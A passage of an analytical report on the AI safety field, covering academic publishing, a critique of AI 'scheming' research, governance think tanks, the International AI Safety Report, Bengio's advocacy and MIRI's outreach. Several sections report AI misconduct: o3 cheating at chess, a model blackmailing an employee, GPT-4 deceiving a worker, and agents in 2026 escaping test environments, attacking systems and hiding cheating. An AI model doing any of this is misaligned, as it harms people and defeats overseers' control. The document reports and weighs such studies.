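This isolation has already wasted some effort. Many newcomers want to work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what the parts of a neural network do. Researchers who study language processing complain that these newcomers ignore mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them.

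Academic philosophers have made a similar case. According to *Disciplined iconoclasm*, David Thorstad, who once worked at the Global Priorities Institute, values academic publishing for the scrutiny it brings and thinks effective altruists rely too much on blogs and forums.

But the contrast with the rest of machine learning is smaller than it may seem. Most machine learning researchers now release papers on arXiv, a website for work that has not yet been peer reviewed. Gleave said that by the time of a conference, people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter. Some AI safety researchers also publish at conferences. In MATS's alumni survey, about a third of the 106 people whose cohort could be identified reported a paper at a leading conference. Among those from the older cohorts, who had had more time to publish, the share was nearly half.

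Peer review also leaves much unchecked. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, and Navaie did not examine ordinary machine learning papers for comparison. Reviewers mostly read a paper without rerunning its experiments, so sending more work to conferences would not by itself provide independent checks.

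### Talking apes and scheming machines

One group of critics compared AI safety research with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, which became an embarrassment for psychology. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words to make new meanings. Herbert Terrace of Columbia University hoped for similar results with his chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded all of Nim's sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

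Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argued that research on AI "scheming" was making the same mistakes as 1970s research on ape language. Scheming means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that the system's developers did not intend. The critics worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and wanted better research because they took the danger seriously.

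Critics first complained about anecdotes. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model deceiving a worker hired through TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model.

The critics also found that many studies had no proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another, models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, and the critics accepted that as cheating. But the researchers had also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, though some of these could have been bad moves.

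Summerfield and colleagues' third complaint was that nobody had said clearly what would count as scheming. In a well-known experiment by Anthropic, a model playing an office assistant learned from emails that an employee was having an affair, and used this for blackmail. The researchers had written the story so that the model had few other ways to reach its goal. The critics suggested testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless subject, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then letting it learn that another was better. If it wavered between the desserts as often as models waver between finishing a task and shutting down, the wavering over shutdown would not be evidence of a wish to survive.

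They objected to words such as "pretending", which imply that a model has beliefs and a settled identity. They compared models to actors, whose behaviour on stage does not show what they would do at home.

Summerfield and colleagues thought the field's insularity made these mistakes more likely. A small, overlapping group had written most of the papers, and its members already believed that superhuman AI might arrive soon. As far as the critics could tell, none of the main studies they examined had been formally peer reviewed.

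A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed most of this. The researcher agreed that controls were essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave of its own accord, but said that not every kind of test needed them. If a company says that its model always follows certain rules, one clear violation proves the company wrong, however contrived the situation. The blackmail study was a test of that kind, and its report had said so prominently. The researcher also defended the language of beliefs and desires. If a chatbot is like an actor playing a character, the character's intentions still matter because users deal with the character.

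The two sides were partly discussing different claims. The blackmail experiment shows that a model can resort to blackmail under pressure, which is useful for a company to know. It provides very little evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary use, but the headlines left many readers thinking it showed that too. The critics' assessment also covers only the evidence up to July 2025, before people at OpenAI lost control of an AI system in 2026.

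This exchange went much better than the one between Drexler and Smalley. The critics named studies they thought were good, the reply conceded a great deal, and it all happened without a journal arranging it. But the critics already had ties to the field. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists their institute among the organisations where its fellows can work. A sceptical computer scientist without such ties might have been received less warmly, or might not have bothered to write.

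### Are computer science departments catching up?

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to see people worried about AI much like religious recruiters. By late 2025, Saphra called AI safety a "super, super hot topic" and said universities had plenty of students for it. Boston University had hired Saphra as a professor, and Krueger already held a post in Montreal.

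Some outside money has also reached university departments. Ahmed told Overthink in 2024 that the field's donors had helped create a pool of about $20 million in grants through the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of university computer science. Coefficient Giving commits far more to the field each year, but departments that have never heard of the donors take a grant from a government agency seriously.

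Most new researchers still train outside universities. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it named 11 organisations that supplied mentors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and METR. None was a university, though the list was not complete. Computing is also getting more expensive. For the programme that starts in January 2027, MATS doubled the maximum computing budget for technical fellows to $16,000 a month, or more than $40,000 each over 12 weeks. A professor with several doctoral students would need that much for each of them every year.

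Universities therefore seem to be catching up much faster in student interest and respectability than in computing power. More students will not close the computing gap unless somebody pays for their experiments. Professors can do useful work on smaller, openly available models. They can also check other people's results, which Navaie found to be rare. If a department hired people for such work with its own money, that would also be better evidence of the field's academic standing than another grant from the usual donors.

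## Expert advice to governments

An official who has to write rules for AI needs someone to explain what a safety test measures, or how many chips it takes to train a leading model. Few civil servants know these things, and the researchers who post on LessWrong mostly write for one another. Some organisations have therefore tried to gain influence by keeping experts ready to answer governments' questions. Campaign groups also brief politicians, but they do so to press for particular policies, whereas an adviser can help an official who has not yet decided what to do.

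### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined Bostrom's Oxford institute in 2017 to lead a programme on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Sandberg explains that the programme was set up because, even if engineers found a way to make AI safe, companies and governments would still have to adopt their method. The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, dates its founding to 2018 and describes itself as the successor to Dafoe's programme and an earlier group at Yale.

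The centre left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. Sandberg says it wanted to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions, which by then included a hiring freeze. But the immediate cause was that Dafoe was offered a senior post at DeepMind, and the university told the centre that he could not hold both appointments. Both accounts may be right, since a group that was content in the faculty could have looked for another Oxford academic to lead it.

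The centre was no less dependent on the field's usual donors after it left the university. By July 2022, it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, a little over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a little over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy therefore provided almost four-fifths of the three funders' total.

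The centre lists publications in *Science*, a leading political science journal and a top machine learning conference, as well as opinion pieces in the *Washington Post*. The list combines work from before and after 2021, so it cannot show whether losing the Oxford name made publishing harder. Dafoe had already spoken to the British Parliament and to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence while at Oxford. Jade Leung, a member of the original Oxford team, later became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

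In July 2023 the centre's Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models, mandatory reporting to regulators, and possibly licences. Some of the co-authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They knew the technology better than most academics could, but the proposed rules would apply to their employers and to any smaller company that wanted to compete with them.

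### Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in January 2019 at Georgetown University in Washington, with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. That was more than 18 times what the foundation had given Dafoe's centre by mid-2022. Jason Matheny, the founding director, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services.

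Matheny had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction, but the Georgetown centre's researchers wrote mainly about the supply of computer chips, China's AI research and the shortage of skilled workers. They also translated Chinese policy documents. Defence officials could use this work even if they had no opinion about superintelligence.

Being part of a university caused the centre much less trouble than it had caused Bostrom's institute. The centre belonged to Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, which trains diplomats and often employs former officials. A researcher who left for the White House after two years was therefore a success for the school, whereas for Oxford's philosophy faculty such a departure mostly meant having to process another appointment.

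The two centres also shared people. Before joining Georgetown, Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied China's AI industry in Beijing as an affiliate of the Oxford group. In June 2019, a few months after the Georgetown centre opened, she testified to a commission that advises Congress on China. She testified again in 2024, to a Senate subcommittee, when she was also known as a former OpenAI board member.

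Several of the centre's staff entered government when Joe Biden became president in 2021. Matheny took a senior White House post in technology and national security, and later headed the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the US government. Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan joined the staff of the National Security Council. Ben Buchanan went to the White House science office and later became its special adviser on AI.

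Khan's work is the best evidence of policy influence. At Georgetown, he studied the machines used to make advanced chips and argued for controlling their export to China, which had to buy the machines from the United States and its allies. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of both the machines and the most advanced AI chips. Few groups funded by the same donors have made recommendations that match a later rule so closely.

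The centre's effect is still uncertain. The US government had begun to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from American chip technology in 2019 and 2020, so officials were already moving in this direction. The centre's research may have had more influence on the details, such as which machines to restrict. In addition, the government's stated aim was to slow China's military, which is different from preventing a catastrophe caused by AI.

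### Did donors buy access?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to fund AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit led by Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked at the Georgetown centre. Critics objected that a billionaire's foundation was paying people who helped to write the rules. They also thought these advisers would lead Congress to focus on distant catastrophes and to favour licences that large AI companies could afford more easily than small ones. Open Philanthropy had ties to two such large companies: it had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

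Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows what to work on or which policies to support. Scientific societies have also paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, because members of Congress have few technical experts of their own. But those fellows come from many disciplines and have many sponsors, whereas Open Philanthropy was paying for much of the research on AI risk as well as for some of the advisers. Agreement between the researchers and the advisers was therefore weaker evidence than it looked.

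The donors paid for access, if that means having people they had supported present when policy was discussed. There is less evidence that they bought policy. Congress passed no licensing law for AI in the two years after the report, even though licences were the policy that critics most suspected the advisers of promoting. Showing that the money changed a decision would require something like an early draft of a bill with a fellow's amendments, and the published criticism contains nothing like that.

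### An experiment with state legislators

Both centres assume that politicians pay attention to expertise. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, tested this in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. They registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned each office one of six messages.

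Some of the emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, an innocent man arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information and fact sheets. A control group received emails with basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each of the three kinds of email came in two versions, one emphasising competition over technology and the other ethics. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that Schiff and Schiff hosted that December.

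The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent relative to the control emails, and stories increased it by 34 per cent. If 50 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story. Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories were just as effective as expert information.

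The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices responded more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI policy. This makes it harder to help the least informed legislators, because some of them work in legislatures with hardly any staff to read the emails.

Because the researchers assigned the emails at random, the differences show the effect of their content. Almost no other study of AI policy measures a counterfactual effect so directly. But clicks and webinar attendance don't show how a legislator will vote. An aide may open a fact sheet out of curiosity, and a legislator may attend a webinar and then oppose every proposal in it. None of the stories that Schiff and Schiff describe was about human extinction, so the result does not show that legislators would respond the same way to a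 warning about it.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of a university's name, since every email came from the same think tank. A centre such as Georgetown's could test this by sending the same briefing under two letterheads. The offices in the experiment also had not asked for advice, whereas an official who calls an expert with a question is already paying attention, and presumably cares more about whether the answer is correct than whether it makes a good story.

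### The Bletchley Park summit and its scientific report

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. They agreed that the most advanced AI posed particular dangers, including misuse and problems of control, and recognised wider effects on fairness, privacy and human rights.

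The governments had no shared account of the evidence for any of this, so Britain commissioned a report and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, provides the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home for the report.

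The table summarises the rules for the first report, from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

| Group | Who chooses it | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The UK government | Decides the scope, the writers and the final wording |
| Writing group | The Chair | Drafts the report |
| Senior advisers | The Chair | Give the writers direction and advice |
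| Expert Advisory Panel | Governments and international organisations | Comments on drafts; members can have their disagreement printed |

If the panel can't agree, the Chair decides. Members who still object may record their views in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government said reports such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired its principles, but the climate panel gives governments more power. Government delegates approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow and gives each government a chance to weaken a sentence. No government can block a sentence in Bengio's report, but this also makes it easier for a government to say it never agreed to the findings.

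Drafts go through two rounds of review. Outside specialists read the early drafts, then the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society comment on a combined draft (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The writers use the comments where they think it appropriate. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the second edition (2026), as did GovAI.

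Many of the panel's experts are not scientists. Of the 31 people on the UK government's list from July 2025, more than half worked for governments or international organisations. China nominated a professor at its Academy of Sciences, Japan nominated a senior executive at Sony, and the United States nominated a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. Officials may be less able to find a mistake in an experiment, but they know what their ministers will ask. The panel's members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries.

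The United States did not back the 2026 edition and gave no public reason. Bengio said it had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Its absence had little effect on the content, but the report lost the support of the government with the most power over the leading AI companies.

### What the 2026 edition says about disagreement

Bengio and colleagues write that the contributors disagree about how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be enough. They report much closer agreement that AI has improved faster than many experts expected, that the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and that methods for managing risks are improving but insufficient.

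The agreement is impressive because the contributors started from very different positions. The writers and advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear a catastrophe, as well as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who have argued that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. But broad findings are easier to agree on. Someone who expects human extinction and someone who expects a wave of fraud can both accept that safeguards are insufficient.

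The report defines loss of control, the subject that most concerns AI risk researchers, as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It says that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas. It also says that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

The report calls its central problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts before the evidence is clear may adopt useless rules that are hard to remove, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report has a similar problem because it relies on evidence published before December 2025, and within a year AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked outside computer systems. These incidents may not meet the report's strict definition of loss of control, but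 an official who relied on the February text in September would have had badly outdated information.

The second edition also covers less than the first. It concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly because a new United Nations panel would cover broader concerns. The narrower focus leaves more room for the most uncertain questions. Some critics will see it as the distraction they warned about, although the report still discusses fraud, sexual images made without consent, and jobs.

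### How governments have used the report

The British technology secretary, Kyle (2025), sent the first edition of the International AI Safety Report to a House of Commons select committee on the day of publication. His ministry, DSIT, said the report would inform discussions at the next summit, in Paris. The ministers responsible for AI in Britain and India wrote forewords to the second edition. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page introduces that edition and names Australia's representative on the panel.

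These are stronger signs of credibility than of policy influence, since governments seldom publish documents they consider unsound. In the letter that came with the report, Kyle also promoted a plan to use AI to speed up economic growth, which he and the prime minister had announced earlier that month. None of these documents adopts a rule or budget because of a finding in the report. Such a link is hard to find because the report's principles require it to be neutral on policy, so it contains no recommendation that a law could copy.

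The clearest trace is at the United Nations. In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, to inform a meeting of governments in Geneva. It warns that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. This is very close to the evidence dilemma. However, Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, so he may have brought the idea to it himself, without any government having taken it from the earlier report.

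### Yoshua Bengio as adviser and advocate

Bengio has campaigned for most of his time as an adviser. He signed the 2023 call for a pause and the statement on extinction before Britain appointed him, and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence while he was Chair. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe AI. It had raised $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2025).

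Bengio became more outspoken in the autumn of 2026. In September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating. He said AI companies admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solution. In October, he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. The scientists also wanted security breaches involving AI to be made public.

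On 8 October, Bengio (2026) published an open letter to researchers in Transformer, telling those who truly put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He admitted that he had played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He did not judge people who stayed, and accepted that they had information and resources that outsiders lacked. But he thought the companies' safety work was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He rejected the argument that America had to beat China, and each company's claim that it had to beat its less responsible rivals.

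The letter was also a recruiting appeal. Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero that month, but that it and similar groups lacked time and people. Both countries also nominate experts to the panel that reviews his report. The rules require contributors to be open about their interests, and the 2026 edition prints LawZero beside his name. These ties do not show that he is biased, and turning against the consequences of his own research was not the convenient choice. But he now runs an organisation that gains staff and money if people believe that the leading companies cannot make AI safe.

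There is a reasonable case for letting one person do both jobs. A scientist who learns of a serious danger while reviewing the evidence may feel obliged to speak about it. Governments knew Bengio's views when they agreed to work with him, and it would be stranger if he kept them private. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the Chair's opinions, and its passage on loss of control is much more cautious than his speech to the Security Council. At the launch of the 2026 edition, he told Transformer that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", which was blunter than the text.

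The difficulty is that Bengio makes the final decisions on that text. In his open letter he wrote, "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", which is a moral judgement that no review of the evidence could establish. A reader who disagrees with it may wonder whether it affected the many small decisions about which studies to include and how confidently to describe them. The companies also comment on drafts and hold much of the information the writers need, and they may share less with a Chair who is urging their safety staff to resign.

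Nobody has shown that Bengio's advocacy has damaged the report. The American government withheld its support eight months before the open letter and gave no reason. A better test will be whether AI companies and sceptics such as Narayanan still want to contribute to the next edition if he chairs it.

Sharing the Chair's final say with someone who has different views would reduce the problem. The UN panel already has two chairs, but the other one, the journalist Maria Ressa, is not a sceptic. When the panel published its first report, she said the risks were "too high", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

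## MIRI's return to public outreach since 2023

Bengio's bluntness could lead the governments and companies he works with to stop trusting him. MIRI had no official role to lose when it returned to public outreach in 2023, ten years after leaving that work to the universities. It now argued that everyone would die unless governments stopped the development of advanced AI everywhere.

### Yudkowsky's article in *Time*

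The new campaign started on 29 March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he had not signed the institute's letter because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024). In December 2023, Chuck Schumer and three other senators invited 16 people, including MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to discuss how to guard against "doomsday scenarios". Schumer began by asking for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

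In his written evidence, *Malo Bourgon Statement*, Bourgon said present-day AI was not an existential threat. But he thought learning to align a smarter system with human aims might take generations of research, and that if someone built one before then, the most likely outcome was human extinction.

### The reasons for the new strategy

In January 2024 Bourgon announced that MIRI would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. He argued that researchers were very unlikely to learn how to make AI safe before companies built something smarter than people. Meanwhile, ChatGPT had made officials and the public more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI would therefore seek an international agreement to halt progress towards such systems until people understood them far better. Bourgon thought this plan was very unlikely to save humanity, but better than any other he knew of.

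MIRI's pessimism about research came partly from its own record. Nate Soares, then its executive director, had written in 2020 that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI now says on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". But MIRI had worked on unusual problems and kept much of its research private, so its failure is weak evidence about what other researchers can do. MIRI also thought there was little time left; in autumn 2023, its researchers' median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away.

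Some readers of MIRI's plans rejected its pessimism altogether. One put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century below 20 per cent, and complained that MIRI relied on analogies and made no predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had once expected a small group to write an AI that improved itself, and had dismissed neural networks, the technology that succeeded. A defender replied that scientists can predict the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. That is true, but as another reader said, climate models also produce predictions for 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton sceptics, object for a different reason, which is that they expect only gradual change.

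The behaviour of the agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 was closer to what MIRI had feared than to what its critics had hoped. But MIRI's strategy depends on the claim that researchers will fail to fix the problem in time, and these incidents do not show that.

The claim that public debate had changed has much better support. A Senate leader would probably not have opened a meeting in 2021 by asking for the probability of doom. However, MIRI thought that statements by Hinton and Bengio had been pivotal, which suggests that academic prestige still mattered a great deal. Being willing to discuss extinction also does not mean being willing to ban a profitable technology.

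The case for a worldwide halt is the least persuasive part of the argument to anyone who does not share MIRI's view of alignment. MIRI's researchers compared four possible futures, including light regulation like today's and one in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks safety research might succeed could rank the four quite differently. The reader who put the risk below 20 per cent also expected AI to be very good for people now alive, and if so, a halt would deprive them of a lot.

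The strategy also met dissent inside MIRI. In a note published with it, one dissenter accepted that a public campaign could help in the short term, but argued that MIRI was best at research. The dissenter expected little regulation within three years, and thought MIRI would achieve more by giving technical arguments to AI companies and governments' scientific advisers than by giving philosophical ones to the public.

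### A deliberately blunt message

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, explained the campaign's strategy in May 2024. Its stated objective was "Shut it Down". Duleba expected the usual political compromises to make any law too weak to be useful, unless politicians understood that advanced AI would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, MIRI asked for an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI work if governments later decided to.

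Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and save its credibility for when it needed it. Duleba answered that many other groups were already doing this, although a lot of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. Duleba also argued that audiences could tell when they were being manipulated, and that a mild message would not persuade anyone to take drastic measures. Duleba accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI for a while. A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety had chosen the opposite approach and persuaded company heads to sign a one-sentence statement that contained no demands.

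MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trusted, especially those with experience in national security. MIRI did not expect to persuade most of the people officials recognise as AI experts, and did not think it needed to. It also wanted voters to press for regulation, and technical readers to catch its mistakes.

This was direct outreach, although MIRI's 2013 review had found that indirect outreach worked better. That finding came when MIRI needed a few mathematicians and donors and had time to reach them through a long novel. It now needed laws, and thought it might have only a few years.

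Duleba also wanted to make MIRI less dependent on Yudkowsky, whose limited time and energy already restricted what the organisation could do. MIRI would therefore look for another spokesperson rather than try to make Yudkowsky more famous. In practice, Soares, who had become MIRI's president, took on many of the public appearances.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow a modern AI by adjusting a vast collection of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing goals into it, and cannot tell from the numbers what it will try to do. In their view, a superintelligent system could therefore pursue something its makers never intended, and people would not be able to stop it. They conclude that if anyone builds such a system with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere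 on Earth, will die".

MIRI says the book placed eighth and seventh on the *New York Times* bestseller list. It has also reported the book's reviews, but not its total sales. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares had asked supporters to order early because early orders count towards a book's first week of sales. His publishers had told him that 10,000 early orders would give the book a good chance of reaching the list and that 20,000 would be a big deal.

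MIRI later told its supporters that the book might never have made the list without them. The book's position on the list therefore partly reflected how well MIRI had organised people who already agreed with it. The authors' interviews are better evidence that the book reached new people. They appeared on Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's podcasts, among many others, and MIRI says their appearances have had millions of views. By June 2026 the book had been published in seven other languages, including Spanish, Korean and Japanese, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later that year.

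MIRI (2025) wrote in its fundraising appeal that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book earned.

### Did bluntness win over informed readers?

Critics disagreed sharply about the book. Kris Yotam's wiki quotes two reviews. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual and to being stuck in a room with students on their first mushroom trip. David Shariatmadari, the *Guardian*'s non-fiction books editor, found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cared about the future had a duty to read it. The *New Yorker* and the *Guardian* both listed it among the year's best books.

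People who already worried about AI risk were divided as well. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Book Review* that when he was helping choose which AI groups to fund, he asked MIRI why it deserved money more than groups with Harvard graduates or Geoffrey Hinton on their side, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander counts himself among the majority in AI safety who are uncertain and confused, so he could see why an organisation with one simple demand might be useful.

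Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, accepted that AI was dangerous but wrote a critical review. She thought the authors' case depended on the assumption that AI's abilities would leap suddenly, which they had not properly defended. Newcomers might not notice this gap, which readers who know the debate will look for first.

Several well-informed people praised the book before it came out, including Bengio, the geneticist George Church, the economist Ben Bernanke and several former directors at the White House National Security Council. Their praise shows that a blunt message did not deter serious readers from being associated with the book, but they may not have wanted a worldwide halt, since people can recommend a book without accepting all of its conclusions.

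In September 2026 Congress reacted to a similar warning from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic after four months and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action that week, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). But the senior Democrat on one House committee thought Coxon was wrong and said people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility.

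MIRI had been saying much the same for years, so the wording alone can't explain the stronger response. Coxon had worked at a leading AI company and given up shares in it, and several current employees agreed in public. A blunt message may work best from someone whose job gave them reason to say the opposite. The wave of incidents that summer had probably also made politicians more willing to listen.

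### The survey at Harvard

MIRI has one direct measurement of how its message affects an audience. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke about the book at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then had 13 minutes for questions.

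In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) describe an anonymous survey given before and after a public event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both times. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent band to the 60 to 80 per cent band, which makes the change look larger than it was. The bands were wide, so a few people crossing a boundary could move the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The table shows how the change in people's estimates varied with how much they had already heard about the subject.

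| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before, and gave a higher estimate afterwards.

This pattern fits the idea that MIRI's message persuades newcomers more than people who know the arguments. Almost any clear talk would probably produce the same pattern, because people who have already thought about a subject have less reason to change their minds. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, but warn that ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

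The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls using the same sentence, 70 per cent of American voters and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates. They had all chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and such people may be unusually easy to persuade.

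There was no control group either, so some of the increase may have come from politeness to the speaker or from spending an hour thinking about the question. The second survey came straight after the event, so it cannot show whether anyone still held the new view a month later. A more informative study would have compared the audience with people who had signed up but heard a talk on something else, and surveyed both groups again later. Soares also had an obvious interest in the result, though he and Kestin list most of these weaknesses themselves.

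### Money

MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years in December 2025. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach. It wanted to raise $6 million so that it would have two years' spending in reserve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that donors gave $1.8 million, which matching funds raised to $3.4 million, or 57 per cent of the target. About 350 people gave, and 195 of them were new donors. The book may have brought in some of the new donors, but as a group new donors gave only 38 per cent of the money.

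Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than MIRI expected to spend that year. The two gifts totalled about seven times the amount given during the fundraiser. MIRI's public campaign thus came to depend heavily on Moskovitz's fortune, which also supports much of the rest of the field.

Donors had little evidence for judging the campaign. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a staff member admitted having no good past examples for outsiders to judge future projects by, because MIRI planned to try new things. The book and its publicity were the nearest comparison. MIRI planned to hire someone to measure which messages worked, but this would have been useful before it spent the money on the book.

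### Outreach and treaty drafting in 2026

By March 2026 MIRI's communications team had grown from five people to 13. The team soon started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hopes that readers who come for these subjects will later become interested in extinction risk. It has thus returned to some indirect outreach, using news instead of a novel.

MIRI also moved closer to street protest. In 2024 Duleba ruled out investing in demonstrations because they did not suit MIRI's strengths. In March 2026 MIRI advertised a march in San Francisco, organised by another group, Stop the AI Race, at which Soares planned to speak. In June it advertised another march and urged readers to ask their representatives to support a halt.

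Other people's work may have reached more of the public than MIRI's own. MIRI promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which Yudkowsky appears, and told supporters it might help pay for them to hire a cinema. The film sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. MIRI's only part in making it was the interviews with two of its staff, so the film's success is hard to credit to MIRI.

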